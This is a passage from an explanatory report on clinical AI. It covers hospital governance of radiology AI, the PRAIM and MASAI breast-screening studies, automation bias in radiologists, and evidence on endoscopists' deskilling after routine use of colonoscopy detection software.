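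An older American study, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), describes what radiologists did with such opinions. Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf did fieldwork in three departments of a large hospital, where radiologists used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the maturity of children's bones. In all three, the tools often contradicted the radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements, questioning each result and trying to relate it to their own knowledge. In the other two, radiologists did not use the AI's results in their final decisions.

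Those tools belong to an earlier generation, so the study doesn't show how often current software is right. Its account of the work involved probably still holds. Questioning an opinion takes time, and at 1,600 disagreements a month, a department that wants its staff to do it has to give them that time.

### Committees that run on goodwill

Someone also has to decide which tools a department should have. Between March 2024 and March 2025, Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions. Half the interviewees were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and most were radiologists or medical physicists, the scientists who look after imaging and radiotherapy equipment. The researchers found that approaches to oversight varied as widely in the United Kingdom as in the United States, despite the NHS's central funding. One American physicist called AI "the Wild West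 in medicine" because some hospitals had no rules for it.

Where rules existed, a few motivated staff had usually created them. The researchers call these staff "governance entrepreneurs", adapting "policy entrepreneurs", political scientists' name for people who invest their own time and reputation in promoting a new policy. They set up committees, decided who should sit on them and wrote the forms that colleagues had to fill in before buying a tool. Many did this unpaid, and some hospitals relied on medical students and trainee doctors who would soon move on. Several of the keenest were physicists who felt that their hospitals overlooked their expertise. Oversight can therefore depend on the initiative of hospital staff even when the tool arrives through a top-down rollout.

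The committees differed on how much power to use. One member, at an American academic hospital, said theirs rarely rejected a tool and instead asked applicants to document or justify it better. The member said that if the committee refused too forcefully, "people are gonna find ways to go around it". Other members saw their committee as a gateway, and some American hospitals required a tool to pass several rounds of tests before anyone could use it.

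Committees have reason to fear that staff will use a refused tool anyway, as shadow AI, but the risk depends on the tool. Image-reading software generally has to connect to the hospital's image archive, which is hard to arrange without the IT department, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone. A radiology committee can therefore probably refuse more often than a committee that deals with chatbots. A committee that never refuses also gives vendors little reason to provide better evidence.

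Purchasing rules further weaken the committees in Britain. A British radiologist said the legally agreed process requires a hospital to ask suppliers for evidence and score their answers, with no real way to try each product on the hospital's own images. Manufacturers were also often reluctant to offer trial periods. Under the Fund, local validation generally came after the contract, when a poor result would be much harder to act on. Mass General Brigham, by contrast, tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. Local testing matters because regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that software will work well on a particular hospital's patients. One British radiologist, whose trust had already deployed some AI tools, had thought that a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in Europe, did guarantee this.

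### Monitoring that nobody owns

Almost all the interviewees agreed that the clinician who uses a tool is responsible for what happens to the patient. They disagreed on who should check whether the tool keeps working. Some suggested each department, others a central group in the hospital, the NHS or an independent body. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to check and relied on vendors to report their own products' performance. A British doctor said the initial approvals took so much effort that monitoring became "an afterthought", although a member of staff doing the same work would face regular audits and appraisals.

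This leaves clinicians answerable for errors they cannot detect. Ganesh and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the nurses at Duke. A person in this position takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Unclear rules also create work for others. A British radiologist described cases in which AI reported a brain bleed, a radiologist reviewed the scan and found none, and the treating doctor questioned the radiologist after seeing the AI result. In one case the doctor insisted on a call to a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night, and there was no bleed. Trusts that show AI results to every clinician need a rule for such disputes more than trusts that show them only to radiology staff.

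NHS England tried to make trusts measure the Fund's results. It released money only after they had supplied baseline figures on their service, and it asked for more figures at intervals after the launch. Seven of the ten networks struggled to provide the data quickly, often because staff had to link records from separate systems by hand. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, and that their ability to do so had apparently played no part in choosing which sites got the money.

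Differences in resources explain much of the unevenness. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (2026) describes one of the better-equipped hospitals, a large British teaching hospital whose radiology department set up its own system for assessing AI. Elsewhere, volunteers applied for short-term grants to keep their committees going. Ganesh and colleagues had little access to staff from poorer hospitals, and their 22 interviews are too few to show how common any arrangement is. But the hospitals they missed are unlikely to have more time for unpaid oversight. Without oversight, a trust may not find out that its software has started missing cancers.

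The government plans to spend another £20 million to bring chest X-ray software to every trust in England by 2029, up from about half now. Some trusts that were not in the first round may be less able to check the results. Working in a network could help them. One network that Ramsay and colleagues studied collected the required data for all its trusts, while each trust carried out its own local audits. A network can also compare the same software across several hospitals and notice when one of them starts to get worse results, which a trust working alone cannot do.

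## Breast screening with AI by choice in Germany and by protocol in Sweden

English trusts set their own rules for AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. In German breast screening, individual radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI. During almost the same months, a written protocol in a Swedish trial fixed how radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Radiologists in both countries found more cancers with AI support. The Swedish result is more reliable, partly because letting radiologists choose when to use AI distorted the German comparison.

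### Two readers for every mammogram

Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, so nearly all mammograms are normal. About six in every 1,000 women in the German study turned out to have breast cancer, and a radiologist who looks at hundreds of images a week can easily miss one. European guidelines therefore recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In Germany they work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they and a head radiologist decide in a consensus conference whether to recall the woman for further tests. Even so, screening caught only about 70% of breast cancers in the German programme between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

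Double reading also takes up a lot of specialists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. AI can enter the process at several points:

- It can sort examinations by risk, so that only the riskier ones get two readers.
- It can replace one of the two radiologists.
- It can act as a third reader and send examinations to the consensus conference that neither radiologist flagged.
- It can mark suspicious areas, or warn a radiologist who is about to pass an examination that it rates as suspicious.

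In Germany, the AI gave radiologists warnings, but two radiologists still read each examination. The Swedish protocol used AI to sort examinations and mark images, and most examinations went from two readers to one.

### Choosing AI one examination at a time

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German study, PRAIM. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. The AI software came from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the study's authors.

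Vara's software rated every examination, but radiologists saw its ratings only if they used Vara's viewer instead of their usual one. The two readers of each examination chose their viewers separately, and a radiologist who used the usual viewer never learned what the AI had shown the other. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one reader submitted a report through Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women, and the control group had the other 201,079.

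The viewer added a "normal" tag in the worklist to the 57% of examinations that the software rated least suspicious, before anyone had read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these without the software's help. If they judged one to be clear, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they had to accept or reject it.

In the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for the safety net. Radiologists had called 2,233 of them clear and so saw the warning. They changed their minds in 1,077 (48%) of these cases. The consensus conference recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer, about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably a little too strong, since the other radiologist might have spotted some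 of them. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The higher detection rate therefore doesn't show how many of the extra detections saved lives and how many were overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

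### How free choice distorted the comparison

Feedback sessions partway through the study revealed that some radiologists were using Vara's viewer to work quickly through the examinations tagged "normal", then switching to their usual viewer for the rest. Nobody had planned for this. The radiologists switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images of a woman's breasts together, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another during a consensus conference.

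This habit would make AI look useless even if it worked. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 hypothetical examinations and the software tags 600 as normal. None of those 600 shows cancer, but six of the other 400 do. If the radiologist uses the AI viewer only for the 600, the AI group has no cancers and the control group has 15 per 1,000, even though AI has not affected how many cancers the radiologist finds.

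Eisemann and colleagues therefore dropped their original analysis plan. They estimated the probability, e, that radiologists would read each examination with AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged it as normal. An examination read with AI got the weight 1 − e, and one read without AI got the weight e. If a pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, each of the 90 got a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten got 0.9, so the weights in each group added up to nine. If a pair always used AI for tagged examinations, those examinations got a weight of zero, because the pair had read none without AI for comparison. The result therefore describes radiologists who sometimes used AI more than those who almost always or almost never did.

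Before adjustment, the AI group had 7% to 8% more cancers detected than the control group, but also more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and removed the rise in recalls.

Several checks support the adjusted result. One analyzed a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of about 10% in either direction remains possible. The adjustment also sorts examinations only into "normal" and "not normal". If radiologists moved the most worrying of the untagged examinations to their usual viewer, the study would still understate the benefit of AI.

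### Sweden's protocol

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Randomisation took place automatically after the mammogram. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists first read the images without the software's marks, then again with them.

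In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, screening detected 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the whole trial, the detection rate was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 50% that giving every woman a single reader would have saved.

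### Why interval cancers matter more

An interval cancer is diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* links these cancers to more aggressive tumours and higher mortality than cancers found at screening. Some are new and fast-growing, so no programme can avoid them all. But a programme that starts missing more tumours should see more interval cancers over the next two years, even if its detection rate is high.

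*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases) in the MASAI trial. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard reading, which they defined beforehand as ruling out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, which is the best single estimate, but the trial can't exclude a modest rise.

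Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it has the same weakness as the detection rate. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers were diagnosed in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later round, so those women got treatment sooner, while others might never have caused trouble.

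The extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused harm can also fit that description. The next screening round should help to show whether the benefit is real, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, that round should find fewer in the AI group.

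Interval cancers also reflect the combined effect of the software and the people using it. If radiologists in MASAI became less careful because the AI had found nothing, the cancers they missed would appear in the interval cancer count. The trial therefore gives some evidence that automation bias did not outweigh the software's benefits, at least in the first 20 months of use.

### Planted mistakes

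In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment that predates these results, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
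|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was harm from wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions probably helped, and the radiologists might have scored below 80% on their own. A wrong rating on the scale also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

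In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. In the 14 cases where the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

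In the 14 cases where the software marked something harmless, by contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They may have learned to dismiss marks, or they may have recalled fewer women overall in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity. All the readers did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also included a far higher proportion of cancers and AI mistakes than radiologists meet in screening. It is good evidence that an AI's failure to mark a visible cancer can make an experienced reader miss it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

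PRAIM's figures hint at the same thing. Among examinations tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Automation bias would produce this pattern, since the tag appears before the radiologist looks and the median reading time for tagged examinations was only 16 seconds. But chance could almost explain a gap based on 45 cancers, and so could radiologists changing viewers when they noticed something odd. Even if the whole gap were real, it would mean about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after safety-net warnings.

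### Ways to reduce the effect

Many hospitals rely on a safeguard in which radiologists read the image before they see the AI's opinion. A small simulation with six radiologists at one centre suggests that this may not be enough. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave the radiologists deliberately wrong AI advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the image, and abandoned a correct first judgement in 34% when they saw it afterwards. These rates measure slightly different errors, but the radiologists were still misled when they read the image first.

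PRAIM's safety net uses the same order, but its warning appears only when the radiologist has called an examination clear, so it can never lead the radiologist to drop a suspicion. At worst, a false warning causes an unnecessary recall. The "normal" tag lacks this protection because it appears before the radiologist's assessment and encourages them to see nothing.

Explaining the AI's advice has had mixed results. In the simulation by Pesapane and colleagues, highlighting the parts of the image behind the advice roughly halved both error rates. But in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, a similar heatmap lowered participants' accuracy, which rose again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. A heatmap without a diagnosis may direct readers' attention without giving them any reason to doubt it.

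Several groups want software to show how certain its results are. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reported in December on a system that shows radiologists how reliable its reading of each mammogram is. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the examinations it cleared were free of cancer. These figures measure accuracy and don't show that radiologists relied on the system more sensibly. The second figure also suggests that the test set had an unusually high proportion of cancers, since more than 99% of women in ordinary screening don't have cancer.

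Developers can also change which errors the software makes. Taib and colleagues suggest setting thresholds so that it misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But a lower threshold usually means more marks, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

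Experience may help readers more with AI's false alarms than with its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on tissue samples, found that people relied on AI more under time pressure.

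Training that only teaches readers to distrust the AI would cause a different error, dismissing its correct findings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that readers who settled disagreements overruled the AI on some women who later proved to have cancer. The software had marked the right spot in about half of those cases.

### What the two studies can show about choice

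Because radiologists in Germany could choose whether to use AI, only one of the two readers used it in 152,970 of the AI group's examinations (59%). The other had not seen the AI's result and could not be swayed by it, which gave women a protection the researchers had not designed. If a rule had made both radiologists use the AI viewer, one misleading "normal" tag could have influenced both readings. Radiologists could also use the viewer with the better zoom for difficult images.

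Letting radiologists choose when to use AI also had a drawback, because the safety net could not help a radiologist who had left Vara's viewer. In the control group, the software rated 3,140 examinations as suspicious enough for a warning, but no radiologist saw the warnings. If those warnings had led radiologists to detect cancer at the same rate as in the AI group, they would have found about 160 more cancers. This is probably an overestimate, since they would have found some of these anyway. But it suggests that selective use was most harmful when radiologists did what they found most convenient, using AI for the easy examinations and not for the hard ones.

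A protocol prevents this because every woman in the AI group gets the same procedure, but any fault in the software or its threshold then applies to everyone at once. In MASAI, only one radiologist read the scans of most women in the AI group, so a cancer that both the AI and that radiologist missed could not be caught in that round. The trial's interval-cancer result is reassuring about this protocol, but it doesn't show that protocols in general are safer than choice, because the two studies differ in too many other ways.

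| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI use | Each radiologist, for each examination | The trial protocol |
| Study design | Observational, with adjustment | Randomised |
| Median age of the women | 58 | 54 |
| Software | Vara, updated ten times during the study | Transpara, version 1.7 |
| Radiologists per AI-supported examination | Two | One, or two for the highest score |
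| Cancers detected per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37 and 38 | 22 and 20 (interim analysis) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Left to a later follow-up | 1.55 and 1.76 |

With or without AI, German radiologists recalled women at nearly twice the rate of Swedish ones, so recall practices already differed between the two countries. The larger gain in Sweden could come from the software, the women's ages, the lower starting rate, the marks or the protocol. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to give screening sites the same software and randomise which sites left its use to the radiologists. They would also have to follow the women for two years to count interval cancers and, to check for deskilling, test the radiologists without AI from time to time, which neither study did.

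Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that the bar for starting is "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. But the trial tested only one version of one product, with one rule for who gets a second reader. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Updating the software therefore changes which women get two readers, even if the region keeps the same protocol.

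## Colonoscopy in Poland after routine AI use

Researchers had a better chance of detecting deskilling at four Polish colonoscopy centres than in the breast-screening studies, because the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The doctors found precancerous growths less often on the days without AI than they had before the centres introduced it, though it is less clear that they had lost a skill.

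### The adenoma detection rate

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones.

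Doctors miss between 20% and 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Detection software analyses the colonoscopy video live and marks anything that looks like a growth. One German system typically draws a box around the spot within about 130 milliseconds, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. The doctor then decides whether the spot is a growth and whether to remove it. The software can't mark a growth behind a fold the doctor has not opened out.

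Pooled results from 20 randomised trials suggest that the software raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Results in ordinary practice vary more. The German system gave experienced doctors little help. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial at Stanford that found no significant difference. The unit then stopped using the software.

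### Before and after at four centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied centres that introduced AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. Whether a patient's examination used AI depended on its date, and the equipment switched the software on or off automatically.

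The researchers looked at diagnostic colonoscopies, most of them for symptoms or follow-up, in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after its arrival to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform these examinations) worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

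| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI came into routine use. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the endoscopists.

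Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, before (0.062 per colonoscopy) as after (0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The growths they missed were therefore probably small and less dangerous. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval is consistent with an increase or decrease of about half.

### The argument for deskilling

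Budzyń and colleagues did not measure skill directly. They inferred its loss from the detection rate, in roughly these steps:

1. The same doctors worked in both periods, so weaker doctors joining the centres cannot explain the fall.
2. The second group of patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after adjustment.
3. Experienced doctors' skills should not otherwise change much within a few months, so the arrival of AI is a likely cause.
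4. An earlier eye-tracking experiment suggests a mechanism. People's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. If that habit persists when the software is off, a doctor will miss growths.

If the argument is right, it also casts doubt on some of the trials that favour AI. When the same doctors do examinations with and without AI, the software may look better partly because using it has made their unaided work worse. In Poland, the detection rate was higher on AI days than on other days in the same months, but lower than in the months before the software arrived. Zhou thinks it is hard to establish whether a trial has this problem without knowing whether the doctors in its comparison group had used AI, which researchers could check.

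### Changing patients and few examinations

The ACCEPT trial randomly assigned patients to days with or without AI, but the comparison with the period before AI was not randomised. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more diagnostic patients off the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

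Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have tired the doctors. This objection is weaker than it looks because the study counted only diagnostic examinations. Screening had stopped for most of the second period, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of those examinations.

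The change in patients is harder to dismiss. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the adjustment only separated those under 60 from the rest, so it treated a 45-year-old and a 59-year-old alike. The researchers also lacked the reason for referral for 35% of patients before routine AI use began and 40% afterwards.

The result on AI days makes this explanation more plausible. Even with software that usually raises detection, the same doctors had a lower detection rate than they'd had without it a few months earlier. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate on days with and without AI. So would doctors becoming less attentive even with the software on, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

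Each doctor also performed few examinations, averaging about 42 before and 34 after. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that in so small a sample, "My own ADR may vary by 8% or more by random chance". The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounting for about two-thirds of the overall fall, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. AI use does not obviously explain this difference, but a run of unusually good results before the change might. Budzyń and colleagues accept that such a return to the average could explain part of the larger falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

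The researchers also concede most of the other objections. They had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they see, and they tested only one product, with experienced doctors. They say they chose a short period deliberately, because a longer one would have given other influences more time to affect the results. They also think the problem extends beyond this product, since people tend to over-rely on such tools in general. Replying to letters about the study, three of the researchers called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. That seems right, since the study is a good reason to look for deskilling but weak evidence of its extent.

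### Losing a skill or losing concentration

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The study's figures support this doubt, since the doctors still did 47% of these examinations without the software after it arrived and so had plenty of unaided practice. If the fall was real, a lapse of attention explains it better than a loss of skill through disuse.

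Losing skills through disuse seems to take much longer. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors work without AI for periods to maintain their unaided skills. The Polish doctors already worked some days without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Doctors may also need feedback on their performance.

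Van de Sande and colleagues also argue that moving effort from one part of the job to another need not do harm. Doctors whom the software helps to spot growths might spend more time exposing the bowel's hidden folds. That is plausible, but it would normally raise the detection rate with AI above the earlier rate, and in Poland the rate with AI was lower. They add that hospitals should measure performance with and without AI separately, and Budzyń and Romańczyk advise doctors to monitor both of their own rates. By a rough calculation, though, reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period. Few doctors could notice their own decline within a year, so centres would have to pool results.

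### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

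| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that range corresponds to a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. The trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, which may account for most of the fall in Poland.

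Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without it. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Both results could then be correct, and the risk would be greatest at hospitals where AI is available only on some days or in some rooms.

Evidence from Japan counts against that reading. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and the others held steady. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the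 team included developers of the software.

In the same data, doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, proposes that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction may explain part of the gap, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so it seems more likely that the patients in the rooms without AI were sicker. If so, the matching of patients failed, which would also make the reassuring result less reliable.

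### Trainees who may never learn

An experienced doctor who relies on AI may lose a skill, but a trainee who has always had AI may never acquire it. A before-and-after comparison can't detect the second problem, because the trainee has no earlier, better performance to compare with. Researchers would have to test doctors who trained with the software against doctors who trained without it, with both groups working unaided.

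Few studies have examined how training with AI affects endoscopists' later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-trained and conventionally trained endoscopists in Kraków, and reported better results for the AI-trained group in later independent work. But the study included only six endoscopists, so a single talented trainee could account for the difference. The October 2026 meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that the software helped these endoscopists while it was on. It describes the effect on their unaided work afterwards as the priority for future research.

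In Norway, the less experienced doctors' gain with AI largely disappeared after they stopped using the software. The raw figures suggest that some of it lasted, but doctors who already had high detection rates did most of the later examinations. After adjusting for this, the odds of detection were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times, 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The doctors seem to have learned little from using the software, but they don't seem to have got worse either. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used AI, so the trial can't show how it affects complete beginners.

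The clearest experiment on learning comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, which clinicians also have to do when checking a tool's output. One short coding task is very different from years of medical training, but the result shows that help with a task can reduce what people learn from it.

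Some hospitals are acting before better evidence is available. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it because it fears that the tools erode skills.

### Little evidence from other specialties

Many clinicians worry about deskilling, but researchers have seldom measured it. In a 2026 survey of American health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of AI and diagnosis across specialties and found direct evidence of lost unaided skill in only one, the Polish study. Sánchez was the only person selecting studies and did not aim to be exhaustive, so the review may have missed others.

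The experiments in which wrong AI advice misled breast radiologists tested for automation bias, not deskilling, so they do not fill the gap.

### How the software arrived, and what each route would predict

The trial's schedule determined when the Polish doctors used AI, although a doctor could ignore the marks on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues do not report who agreed to join the trial on each centre's behalf or whether a doctor could decline. The software was therefore at least on by default. Since all 19 doctors worked under the same arrangement, the study can't show whether deskilling is more likely after a top-down rollout than after clinicians adopt AI themselves.

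No study has tested the following reasoning about the two routes. If a hospital makes detection software compulsory for every examination, all its doctors stop working unaided at the same time. When the system fails, for instance after a cyber-attack, no colleague has recent practice working without it, and the senior doctors who teach trainees have lost the same habits. But the hospital knows the date of the change and has records from before it, so it can measure a decline. It can also order periods without AI.

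If doctors choose for themselves whether to use AI, some will keep working without it, and they can teach or cover when the tool breaks down. A decline in skill among the doctors who do use it would be hard to detect, because usually nobody records who used the tool and when. Users would also differ from non-users in skill and enthusiasm, which would distort any comparison.

A top-down rollout can make it easier to measure doctors' unaided skill, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In late 2022 the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, bought more than 100 detection devices. According to MedPath, it could not afford them for every hospital, so it allocated them at random. It also built a dashboard that shows each endoscopist's detection rate. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the rate rose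 from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. This is strong evidence that having the software available raises detection, but it doesn't show how the doctors would now perform without it. Some doctors feared over-reliance and poorer training for new colleagues.

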